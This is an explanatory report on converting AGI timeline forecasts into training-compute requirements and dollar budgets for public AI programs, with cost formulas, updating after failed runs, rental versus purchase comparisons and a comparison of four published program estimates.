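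Developers differ widely in how much capability they get from each FLOP. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the startup Magic, reports that the company matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for about $0.5 million. If the same advantage held at larger scales, a run that takes 1e28 FLOP with DeepSeek's methods would take 2e26 with Magic's, and its cost would fall from $16 billion to $320 million. Nobody knows whether it would hold, since many efficiency gains fade as runs grow. But a state program that recruits the second-best team could overpay by more than any error in its chip price estimates would cost it.

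### From a forecast date to a FLOP figure

Forecasters mostly give dates. To turn a date into an amount of compute, suppose that the AI in question comes out of the largest run anyone does in that year:

implied requirement = largest run today × (yearly growth)^(years until the forecast date)

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

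The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on November 10, 2026. The update forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. If the largest run at the end of 2026 is 1.3e27 FLOP, a year's growth brings it to 6.5e27 FLOP, and the final run costs about $10 billion.

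That figure assumes 2027 methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the year, a program still using 2026 methods would need 2e28. Lifland and colleagues also think that AI is already speeding up AI research. If algorithms are improving at twice their old pace, they become nine times as efficient in a year, and the requirement with 2026 methods is closer to 6e28. So even a forecast one year out is uncertain by an order of magnitude, although a ministry could still plan around it.

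In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions) when a broader milestone would be reached. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines the milestone as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing at most five times as much to run as the human labor. Assuming the milestone is reached this century, which the median respondent thought 80% likely, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

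The next table applies the formula to both forecasts. In the third column, the fivefold growth continues. In the last, compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, after which spending rises by only 20% a year, as in the central scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). With chips improving 1.35-fold a year per dollar, compute then grows about 1.6-fold a year.

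| Forecast | Date (end of year) | Implied FLOP, 5x a year throughout | Implied FLOP, slower after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 6.5e27 | 6e27 |
| Panel: experts' 25% date | 2039 | 1.6e36 | 4.5e31 |
| Panel: superforecasters' median | 2047 | 6e41 | 2e33 |
| Panel: experts' median | 2050 | 8e43 | 9e33 |

The choice of growth rate hardly affects the compute estimate for 2027, but it changes the estimate for 2050 by a factor of about ten billion. Under steady growth, the experts' median date implies several hundred times as much compute as Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution, which nobody on the panel can have had in mind. Epoch's own 90% range for the historical trend is fourfold to sixfold growth a year. Over one year, they differ by a factor of 1.5, and over 24 years by a factor of about 17,000.

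Assuming slower growth lowers the estimate but doesn't make it usable. The estimate would still apply to the algorithms of 2050, and converting it to those of 2026 would require guessing 24 years of algorithmic progress. A more basic problem is that a forecast date implies an amount of compute only if panelists think a lack of compute is what delays AGI. A panelist who says 2050 might instead expect a long wait for a new idea, or for running costs to fall to five times a human wage.

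Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the scaling trends can continue to 2030, when fivefold growth would bring the largest run to about 8e29 FLOP. Longer training, which has supplied about a third of the scaling, may stop contributing earlier, because Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A forecast that AGI will arrive after 2030 therefore gives a budget office only a rough lower bound, because either the requirement is above 1e30 FLOP or something other than compute is missing. The panel's answers are better used as a reason to give that outcome a large share of the probability.

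### One more factor of ten, several, or none

Lifland and colleagues are the most optimistic about how close existing systems are, at least to automating AI research. If they are right that this will happen in 2027, a training run about five times the size of the largest one in 2026 will be enough, given another year of better algorithms. With 2026 algorithms, it would take a run 15 to 45 times the size of that 2026 run. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. From this they calculate a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

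The forecast doesn't depend on a single estimate. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while extrapolating how much faster Anthropic's staff report working gives mid-2028. Among the model runs that match METR's figure, the median is February 2027. The strength of this approach is that it extrapolates from what AI already does inside a company, so it doesn't require a theory of how smart a given number of FLOP will make an AI.

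The data are the weak point, because METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and employees may overrate how much AI helps them. Helping a researcher is also different from replacing one. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

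Not long before, the forecasters had allowed for much later dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave each author's dates for an easier milestone, AI that could take over a leading company's coding. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Others expect AGI to require several more orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* gives an early version of the argument, that research consists of very long tasks, which "may require several OOM more compute". This applies Cotra's effective horizon to research, the work that matters most. Progress in 2025 was fairly consistent with this view. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, notes that developers had by then greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and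 completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that "this progress didn't involve any very large jumps".

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, argues that if models trained with the compute of about 2030 still fall short, and reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had, AGI "might take a while. Possibly decades". By then, compute will be growing three to four times more slowly and developers will have used up the natural text. The text shortage could start to limit training well before that. A 2e28 FLOP run of an efficient design would ideally train on about 900 trillion tokens, but developers may have only about 200 trillion distinct ones. They can compensate by repeating data or building a bigger model, but the extra compute then improves the model less than the scaling laws predict.

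The slow years may have been a poor test, though. A reply in the discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out that models both notably larger than the original GPT-4 and trained with all the current techniques appeared only in late 2025. Before that, developers had mostly been improving small models, so the lack of large jumps is weak evidence of what ten times the compute would do. Greenblatt's own figures also show some acceleration, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

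The third position is that AI lacks the ability to keep learning from experience, rather than compute. A new employee is often not much use in the first week but very useful after a year of learning on the job, whereas a model does most of its learning before it is deployed. If training on more data doesn't produce that ability, then a run a thousand times larger yields a more knowledgeable system with the same gap, and no FLOP figure is right. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI "struggles to learn from experience" on a benchmark built around a complex board game, which is some evidence for this position.

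R&D World, a trade publication, comes close to this view in suggesting that Grok 5 could mark "the apex of the “Naïve Scaling” era". Lifland and colleagues, whose original model used time horizons to set the compute needed for automated coding, concede part of the point. In August they wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or "whether any finite value would".

The history of reasoning models can support either side. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without the technique. A new idea improved capabilities more than several years of larger runs did. But it came from companies that could afford many experiments, and it did not take decades to arrive. Someone who accepts the third position should still buy compute, but use it for thousands of medium-sized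 experiments instead of one enormous run.

The evidence does not settle the matter, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the returns to scaling "deeply uncertain". The first position looks strongest for AI research, where the measured speedup is already large. It looks much weaker for the panel's milestone, which covers every non-physical occupation. A training run ten times as large as the largest of 2026 would cost about $21 billion, and one a thousand times larger again would cost about $21 trillion. The third position gives no compute requirement from which to estimate a cost.

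### Updating after a run that falls short

A program learns more about the compute requirement each time it finishes a run. Suppose its planners know only that 1e27 FLOP is too little, since the models of 2026 used about that much, and assume that 1e31 is enough. They consider the requirement equally likely to fall in each of the four orders of magnitude in between, and plan runs of 1e28, 1e29, 1e30 and 1e31 FLOP, stopping at the first that produces AGI. The last column of the table shows the average total cost of the remaining runs, including the next one.

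| Largest run that has failed | Next run | Price of next run | Chance that it succeeds | Expected remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1e28 | $16 billion | 1/4 | $4.9 trillion |
| 1e28 | 1e29 | $160 billion | 1/3 | $6.6 trillion |
| 1e29 | 1e30 | $1.6 trillion | 1/2 | $9.6 trillion |
| 1e30 | 1e31 | $16 trillion | 1 | $16 trillion |

After the 1e28 run fails, the planners are closer to success and further from being able to afford it. The chance that the next tenfold step works has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, because one of the four possibilities is gone and the other three are still equally likely. The expected remaining cost has risen because the possibility that went was the cheapest one. At the start, the program had to pay for the first run in any case, for the second with probability 3/4, for the third with probability 1/2 and for the fourth with probability 1/4:

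$16 billion + 3/4 × $160 billion + 1/2 × $1.6 trillion + 1/4 × $16 trillion ≈ $4.9 trillion

After the failure it is certain to pay for the second run, and the other two have become more likely:

$160 billion + 2/3 × $1.6 trillion + 1/3 × $16 trillion ≈ $6.6 trillion

The second sum excludes the $16 billion it has already spent, which is small beside the other amounts. A failure raises the expected remaining cost whenever the failed run cost less than its chance of success times the expected cost before the run. Here the run cost $16 billion, well below the threshold of $1.2 trillion (a one-in-four chance of success times $4.9 trillion).

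A program director can truthfully tell a finance minister that the next run is more likely to succeed than the last one was. The minister might respond by calculating the cost of each percentage point of that likelihood, which was $640 million for the first run and will be $4.8 billion for the second. The program should have written a stopping rule beforehand to decide whether to continue at that price.

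The improving odds depend on the planners having started with equal odds for each range. A planner closer to the first position might give 70% to the range between 1e27 and 1e28 and 10% to each of the other three. After a failed 1e28 run, this planner also gives the next run a 1/3 chance of working, but that is down from 70% for the first run. A planner who takes the third position seriously can add a fifth possibility, that no amount of compute is enough, and start with 1/5 on each. After the first failure, the chance that the next run works and the chance that no run ever will both rise from 1/5 to 1/4. After three failures, both are 1/2, whereas the table shows the next run as certain to work.

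Pass or fail is also a crude way to judge a run that cost $16 billion. GPT-4.5 took nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* notes that it was widely considered underwhelming. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* compared it with a trend drawn through eight Llama 3 models, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and which Meta had released within eight months, and found it on or above the trend. The run had produced about the improvement that ten times the pre-training should produce, but people had hoped for more. A program that records its predicted scores before a run can distinguish a model that missed the trend from one that followed it and still wasn't AGI. Missing the trend suggests a fault in the training recipe, which may be cheap to fix, while following it without reaching AGI is better evidence that the requirement is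 high.

The table also treats the four runs as if they used the same methods. If the second run comes two years after the first, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its 1e29 FLOP are equivalent to 9e29 FLOP with the first run's methods. The second run then covers almost two of the three remaining orders of magnitude, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to about 2/3 at the same cost of $160 billion.

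## Turning a compute figure into a program's cost

The rate of $1.60 per billion billion operations depends on how fast a chip is, how much of that speed a training run achieves, and what an hour on the chip costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, combine the three in one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

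The part in parentheses is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Dividing the run's FLOP by that number gives the chip-hours the run needs.

An H100 peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 1e27 FLOP costs $1.6 billion:

9.89e14 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25e18 FLOP per chip-hour

1e27 ÷ 1.25e18 ≈ 800 million chip-hours

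800 million × $2 = $1.6 billion

| Final training run | H100-hours | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | 800 million | 330,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1e28 FLOP | 8 billion | 3.3 million | $16 billion |
| 1e29 FLOP | 80 billion | 33 million | $160 billion |
| 1e30 FLOP | 800 billion | 330 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 1e31 FLOP | 8 trillion | 3.3 billion | $16 trillion |

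The formula assumes that the hourly price stays the same however many chips the buyer wants. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of just over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. A government that wanted 33 million of them for 100 days would push the price up long before it got them all, so the cost estimates for 1e29 FLOP and above are probably too low.

The $2 price is close to what one large customer has paid. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, and OpenAI paid about $2.07 per H100-equivalent hour.

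The 35% utilisation is harder to defend for a modern training run. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, partly because the companies they studied used H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily, and Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for it because the model is mostly generating attempts at problems, which keeps the chips less busy. They give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, a run of 1e28 FLOP costs $56 billion instead of $16 billion. If half the operations are pre-training at 35% and half are reinforcement learning at 10%, it costs $36 billion. The $1.60 rate is therefore fair for pre-training but low for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

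### The same run at late-2026 prices

The H100 came out in 2022, and a program that started now would probably want newer chips. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers post. In November 2026 the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips was $5.45 an hour. The group includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, but also an AMD chip and a gaming card, so the price for a B200 alone may be higher. Epoch AI rates the GB200, a close relative of the B200, at 2.53 H100s, which makes its 16-bit peak about 2.5e15 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation:

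1e28 ÷ (2.5e15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 3.2 billion chip-hours

3.2 billion × $5.45 ≈ $17 billion

The next table compares this with other ways to price the same run. The second H100 price is the March 2026 value of a spot-market index from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

| Chip, number format and hourly price | Chip-hours for 1e28 FLOP | Price of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, $2.00 | 8 billion | $16 billion |
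| H100, 16-bit, $2.82 | 8 billion | $23 billion |
| Newest group, 16-bit, $5.45 | 3.2 billion | $17 billion |
| Newest group, 8-bit, $5.45 | 1.6 billion | $8.6 billion |

The new chip does two and a half times as much work as the old one, but its rent is slightly more than two and a half times as high. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years in the long run, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a budget office might reasonably have expected a discount by now. High demand seems to have canceled it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent, and Sarı's median rental price for the newest group was only $2.12 in October 2024.

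Prices also change too quickly for annual budgets to track. The investor Tunguz found that the B200's premium over the older H200 had shrunk to $0.28 an hour by November 2025, then widened to $1.80 in the second quarter of 2026. On 3.2 billion chip-hours, an increase of $1.52 an hour adds about $5 billion.

The 8-bit row applies only to a program that can train its model in 8-bit format without losing quality. Of the models that Denain and Wu priced, only MiniMax-M2 was trained that way.

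The price of compute also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2 billion of charges for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multiyear contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that this may be why the company is locking in so much long-term capacity. A government that wants several million chips for 100 days needs a very large amount of compute on a short contract. It can get a better rate by signing for several years, but then it has to pay for the full term.

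### Buying the chips

A government could also buy the hardware, which is what Berg and Ho assume for their $244 billion a year over three years. In their calculation, 80% of the money goes to hardware, and each dollar initially buys 2.2e10 FLOP/s, rising 1.3-fold each year. The program then uses everything it has bought for 100 days (8.64e6 seconds) at 40% utilisation, with a factor of two for the 8-bit format:

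0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 × 8.64e6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The total of $732 billion comes to about $6 billion per 1e27 FLOP, nearly four times the rental price.

The difference arises mainly because the chips outlast the 100-day run. At Berg and Ho's starting prices, an H100 and its share of the other costs come to about $56,000. Spread over 100 days, that is $23 an hour, almost 12 times the rental price. Spread over four years, the period they use to write off chips elsewhere in their analysis, it is $1.60 an hour, slightly less than the rental price. The gap in their total is fourfold instead of twelvefold because they also assume 8-bit training, better chips in the second and third years, and higher utilisation, all of which would make renting cheaper too.

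Four years is a realistic working life for a leading AI chip. Epoch AI found that the median time from such a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Owning hardware tends to be cheaper than renting it once the hardware's cost is spread over its use. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced the same training runs both ways in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* and found that renting cost about twice as much, on average, as owned hardware and its electricity.

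More recent prices give a similar result. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the whole gigawatt reaches the computing equipment, it can power about 480,000 GB200s. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, those chips complete about 7e27 8-bit FLOP, so the up-front cost is about $5 billion per 1e27 FLOP.

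That works out to about $79,000 for each installed chip, well above the price of the chip alone. IntuitionLabs, a technology firm that compiled prices in September 2026, cites estimates of $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200. It puts a server with eight of them at $400,000 to $500,000, or $50,000 to $62,500 per chip. The networking, building, cooling and power supply make up the rest. A budget that multiplies the number of chips by their list price may leave out half of what a data center costs.

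At these prices, buying a chip becomes worthwhile after about 21 months of continuous use. Renting a new chip costs $5.45 an hour, while running one the government already owns costs about $0.21. The saving of $5.24 an hour recovers the $79,000 outlay after about 15,000 hours. A program that will close after one 100-day run should rent if it can find the chips. One that expects to train models for three or four years should buy or sign a long lease, unless it can negotiate a rental price well below $5.45.

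### From the final run to the whole program

The prices so far cover only the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

The two Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute, which was $141 million in a year for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released in a period starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for the work some months before a release. They estimated each model's FLOP and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Because they didn't know the utilisation or the hourly price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.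 Each repetition used the same price for every model and the same utilisation for each type of training, so an error in either would affect all the models together instead of averaging out.

The resulting error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.)

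The OpenAI figure rests on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI put the total at $5 billion, with $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. The reports mentioned only $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. The cost of the largest of those runs, GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. All three values are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges, but even a smaller error would change the final runs' share considerably.

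The ratio of all research compute to the final run's compute is 1 divided by each share, or 10.4 for OpenAI, 8.1 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax. The next table multiplies the rental prices by a range of 4 to 10.

| Final training run | Price of the final run | All research compute, at 4 times | All research compute, at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion |
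| 1e28 FLOP | $16 billion | $64 billion | $160 billion |
| 1e29 FLOP | $160 billion | $640 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 1e30 FLOP | $1.6 trillion | $6.4 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 1e31 FLOP | $16 trillion | $64 trillion | $160 trillion |

Salaries come on top, but they change the total far less than the choice between 4 and 10 does.

The multiplier applies to dollars, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, because researchers stop to fix errors and chips sit idle between jobs. If a company spends nine times as much on experiments as on its final runs, the experiments probably involve fewer than nine times as many operations.

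The multiplier also applies only to the rental price. A government that buys its chips can use them for experiments before the final run starts. Suppose that, under Berg and Ho's plan, each year's chips are ready at the start of the next year and the final run begins when the last chips are in place. By then, the chips from the first two years could have done about three times as much computing as the final run will. The $732 billion would therefore already pay for a program with a multiplier of about 4, and multiplying it by 4 would count the cost of the experiments twice.

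### Does the multiplier hold at 1e29?

OpenAI's share implies that its final runs for 2024 cost about $480 million in total. A single run of 1e29 FLOP would cost more than 300 times as much, so applying the same multiplier to it is a long extrapolation.

The best reason to expect a lower multiplier is that much of research doesn't have to grow with the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and that about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and development. If the split is the same this year, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on research compute. A government that spent that much each year on experiments would spend $75 billion over three years. With a final run of 1e28 FLOP, the program would cost $91 billion in total, a multiplier of nearly 6. With a run of 1e29 FLOP, it would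 cost $235 billion, a multiplier of about 1.5.

A program can also save money by copying what others have learned. Companies behind the frontier can read published papers, study a rival's model, or train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can skip many experiments. MiniMax matches that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. In any case, a program can copy only what others have already done. The largest runs of 2026 probably took about 1.3e27 FLOP, so a government could copy known methods for a run of that size, but not for one of 1e29 FLOP, which would be almost two orders of magnitude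 larger.

That lead is a reason for the multiplier to stay high, since a method that works at one scale can fail at the next. Developers therefore do what Berg and Ho call "derisking runs" before a big one, but GPT-4.5 still took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Suppose the program does three trial runs at a tenth of full size, three at a hundredth, and so on. These add a third of the final run's price, or about $53 billion at 1e29. If the first full-size attempt fails, the program pays another $160 billion. With the $75 billion for other experiments, the total is about $450 billion, a multiplier of 2.8.

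The companies' history suggests an even higher figure. OpenAI's research compute spending rose fivefold, from $5 billion in 2024 to perhaps $25 billion in 2026. Over the same period, the largest runs grew by a factor of six or seven, from about 2e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 to about 1.3e27. Research spending grew almost as fast as the runs did, although no technical rule ties the two together. Larger models may need larger experiments, and demand for synthetic data probably rises as natural text runs short. Or the companies may just have had more money and spent it on research that seemed worthwhile. A government could forgo the optional research but not the work that larger models require, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from each.

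For a run of 1e28 FLOP, a multiplier of 4 to 10 is reasonable. For 1e29, the lower end should drop to about 2, which gives a program cost of $320 billion to $1.6 trillion. An office that has to defend a figure in that range would do better to ask the program's engineers how many trial runs they plan, at what sizes, and how many full-size failures they want to be able to afford, since the table lists a price for each.

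### What companies reported spending in 2026

Anthropic's filing to sell shares provides the most detailed recent check on these sums. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent this amount in the first half of the year, almost four times the $2.3 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts third-quarter spending at $9.9 billion and the nine-month total at $18.8 billion.

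Only part of Anthropic's compute bill is comparable to the cost of a government program, which would not be serving millions of paying customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the first-half bill was for serving customers. If the rest was for research and that share held through September, Anthropic spent about $12.5 billion on research compute in nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in all of 2025.

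A run of 1.3e27 FLOP costs $2.1 billion at the standard rate. Anthropic's multiplier was about 6 if it did one run of that size in the nine months, and about 2 if it did three. For OpenAI, with $25 billion over a full year, the multiplier is 12 for one run and 4 for three. If the companies trained in the 8-bit format, which the 1.3e27 estimate assumes, each run cost about half as much and all four multipliers double. These figures are compatible with a range of 4 to 10, but they can't narrow it unless the companies disclose how many large runs they do. They do make it very unlikely that final runs account for most of a leading developer's compute budget.

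A government that wants to match a competitor also has to work with figures that go out of date within months. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Epoch AI puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A budget that matched Anthropic's 2025 spending and took a year to pass would buy about a sixth of the compute the company was using by then.

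Announced commitments are a poor substitute for spending figures. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, mostly for compute, which is more than the $732 billion in Berg and Ho's national project. But the payments run until 2045, with about half due before 2031 and $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026. The 12-month figure is the one comparable to an annual government budget, though it still includes compute for serving customers.

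### Mistakes that change the answer

Several errors recur when people turn a compute figure into a budget. For a run of 1e28 FLOP, which costs $16 billion at the standard rate, they have these effects:

- Quoting the final run as the whole cost gives $16 billion for a program that may need $64 billion to $160 billion. Estimates of what a well-known model cost to train often cover only the final run, so the error is easy to import from a news report.
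- Mixing number formats gives $8 billion. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's 8-bit speed, 1.979e15 FLOP/s, while the price table uses the 16-bit speed, which is half that. Anyone who takes the first figure for a run in 16-bit numbers halves the bill by accident. Two 8-bit speeds can differ as well: Denain and Wu use 1.513e15 for the H800.
- Taking the peak speed for the achieved speed gives $5.6 billion. For reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the same mistake understates the cost tenfold.
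- Treating effective FLOP as physical FLOP gives $144 billion for a run in 2026, if the effective figure is by 2024 standards and algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since.

The errors multiply when combined. An office that uses the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run, assumes the chips achieve it in full, and leaves out the experiments will budget $2.8 billion when it needs 23 to 57 times as much. If it also treats effective FLOP as physical FLOP, the figure rises to $25 billion. That is close enough to the correct $16 billion for the final run that a reviewer who checks only the total could easily approve it.

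## What published program estimates assume about compute

Four published estimates of the cost of a large public AI program are detailed enough to check. They range from about $35 billion to more than $1 trillion and cover programs with rather different purposes.

The cheapest program is the European laboratory proposed in *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), written for a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The public laboratory would be modeled on CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva, and would cost €31.5 billion over three years (about $35 billion at $1.10 to the euro). It would aim to invent trustworthy general-purpose AI, not to reach AGI. The paper called for hardware competitive with that of the leading companies by 2026, but advised the EU not to try to beat American companies at their own methods. The laboratory would instead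 explore neglected methods through 3 to 10 separate research programs. A follow-up on its governance, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), kept the estimate at €30 billion to €35 billion.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that it would cost a coalition of "middle powers", starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, about $500 billion over four years to own a model as good as the best American ones. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was writing in June, days after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. He presents the result both as a plan and as a possible *reductio ad absurdum*, and expects that no treasury will pay for it.

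The $732 billion project that Berg and Ho describe is a thought experiment about how fast the US government could scale up training. They say they are neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

The trillion-dollar figure is a forecast from Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take over the race to AGI by 2027 or 2028, that Congress will appropriate "trillions for chips and power", and that a national effort will build the trillion-dollar cluster in record time.

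### The same yardstick for all four

Only Berg and Ho turn their money into a training run. To compare the four, suppose that each program puts all its chips on one run for 100 days (8.64e6 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

implied run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64e6

The European laboratory would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each of which contains two B200 chips. NVIDIA lists a 16-bit peak of 1e16 FLOP/s for the superchip, but that speed assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Ordinary training gets half as much. SemiAnalysis gives the usable peak as 2.5e15 FLOP/s for each B200, so the laboratory's run would come to:

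400,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.5e27 FLOP

Leicht's program would buy about 3 million "Blackwell-class" chips, the generation to which the B200 belongs. By the same sum they give 2.6e28 FLOP.

Berg and Ho allocate 80% of their $732 billion to hardware, enough for about 17 million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit speeds, these would complete 5.9e28 FLOP in 100 days, half the published figure of 1.2e29, which assumes 8-bit training. The other three estimates would also double with 8-bit training, so this comparison uses 16-bit speeds throughout.

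They also reach their answer by a second route, which starts from what American companies were going to buy anyway. They value the AI hardware already in the US at about $99 billion, project Nvidia's sales forward at an average of about $230 billion a year, and suppose that the government pools all of it. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents, which they convert to "around 3e29 FLOP". The conversion looks too high:

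27 million × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 9.2e28 FLOP

Doubling for 8-bit training gives 1.8e29. Reaching 3e29 would require 65% utilisation, well above the 40% in the first route. The error doesn't change the main conclusion that a national project could manage a run of 2e29 by the end of 2027. Correcting it brings the two routes closer together, so that they differ by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

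Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster has about 100 million H100-equivalents, which implies a run of 3.4e29 FLOP.

| Program | Kind of budget | Price | H100-equivalents | Implied run | Cost of hardware per 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (2024) | Competitor-matched | $35 billion over 3 years | 1 million | 3.5e27 | $8 billion |
| Middle-power coalition (2026) | Competitor-matched | $500 billion over 4 years | 7.6 million | 2.6e28 | $11 billion |
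| US national project (2025) | Capped | $732 billion over 3 years | 17 million | 5.9e28 | $10 billion |
| Trillion-dollar cluster (2024) | Extrapolated from companies' past growth | Over $1 trillion by 2030 | 100 million | 3.4e29 | $3 billion |

The last column shows the cost of the chips and the equipment around them, plus buildings for the first two programs, divided by the size of the run. The cost per unit of compute is nearly the same for the first three programs, from $8 billion to $11 billion per 1e27 FLOP. Their total prices differ by a factor of 21 and their compute by a factor of 17, so almost all of the gap between $35 billion and $732 billion comes from the amount of compute in each program.

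The trillion-dollar cluster fits the pattern less well. It has nearly six times the compute of the US project at about 1.4 times the cost, mostly because Aschenbrenner assumes 2030 chips, which he expects to be much cheaper per operation.

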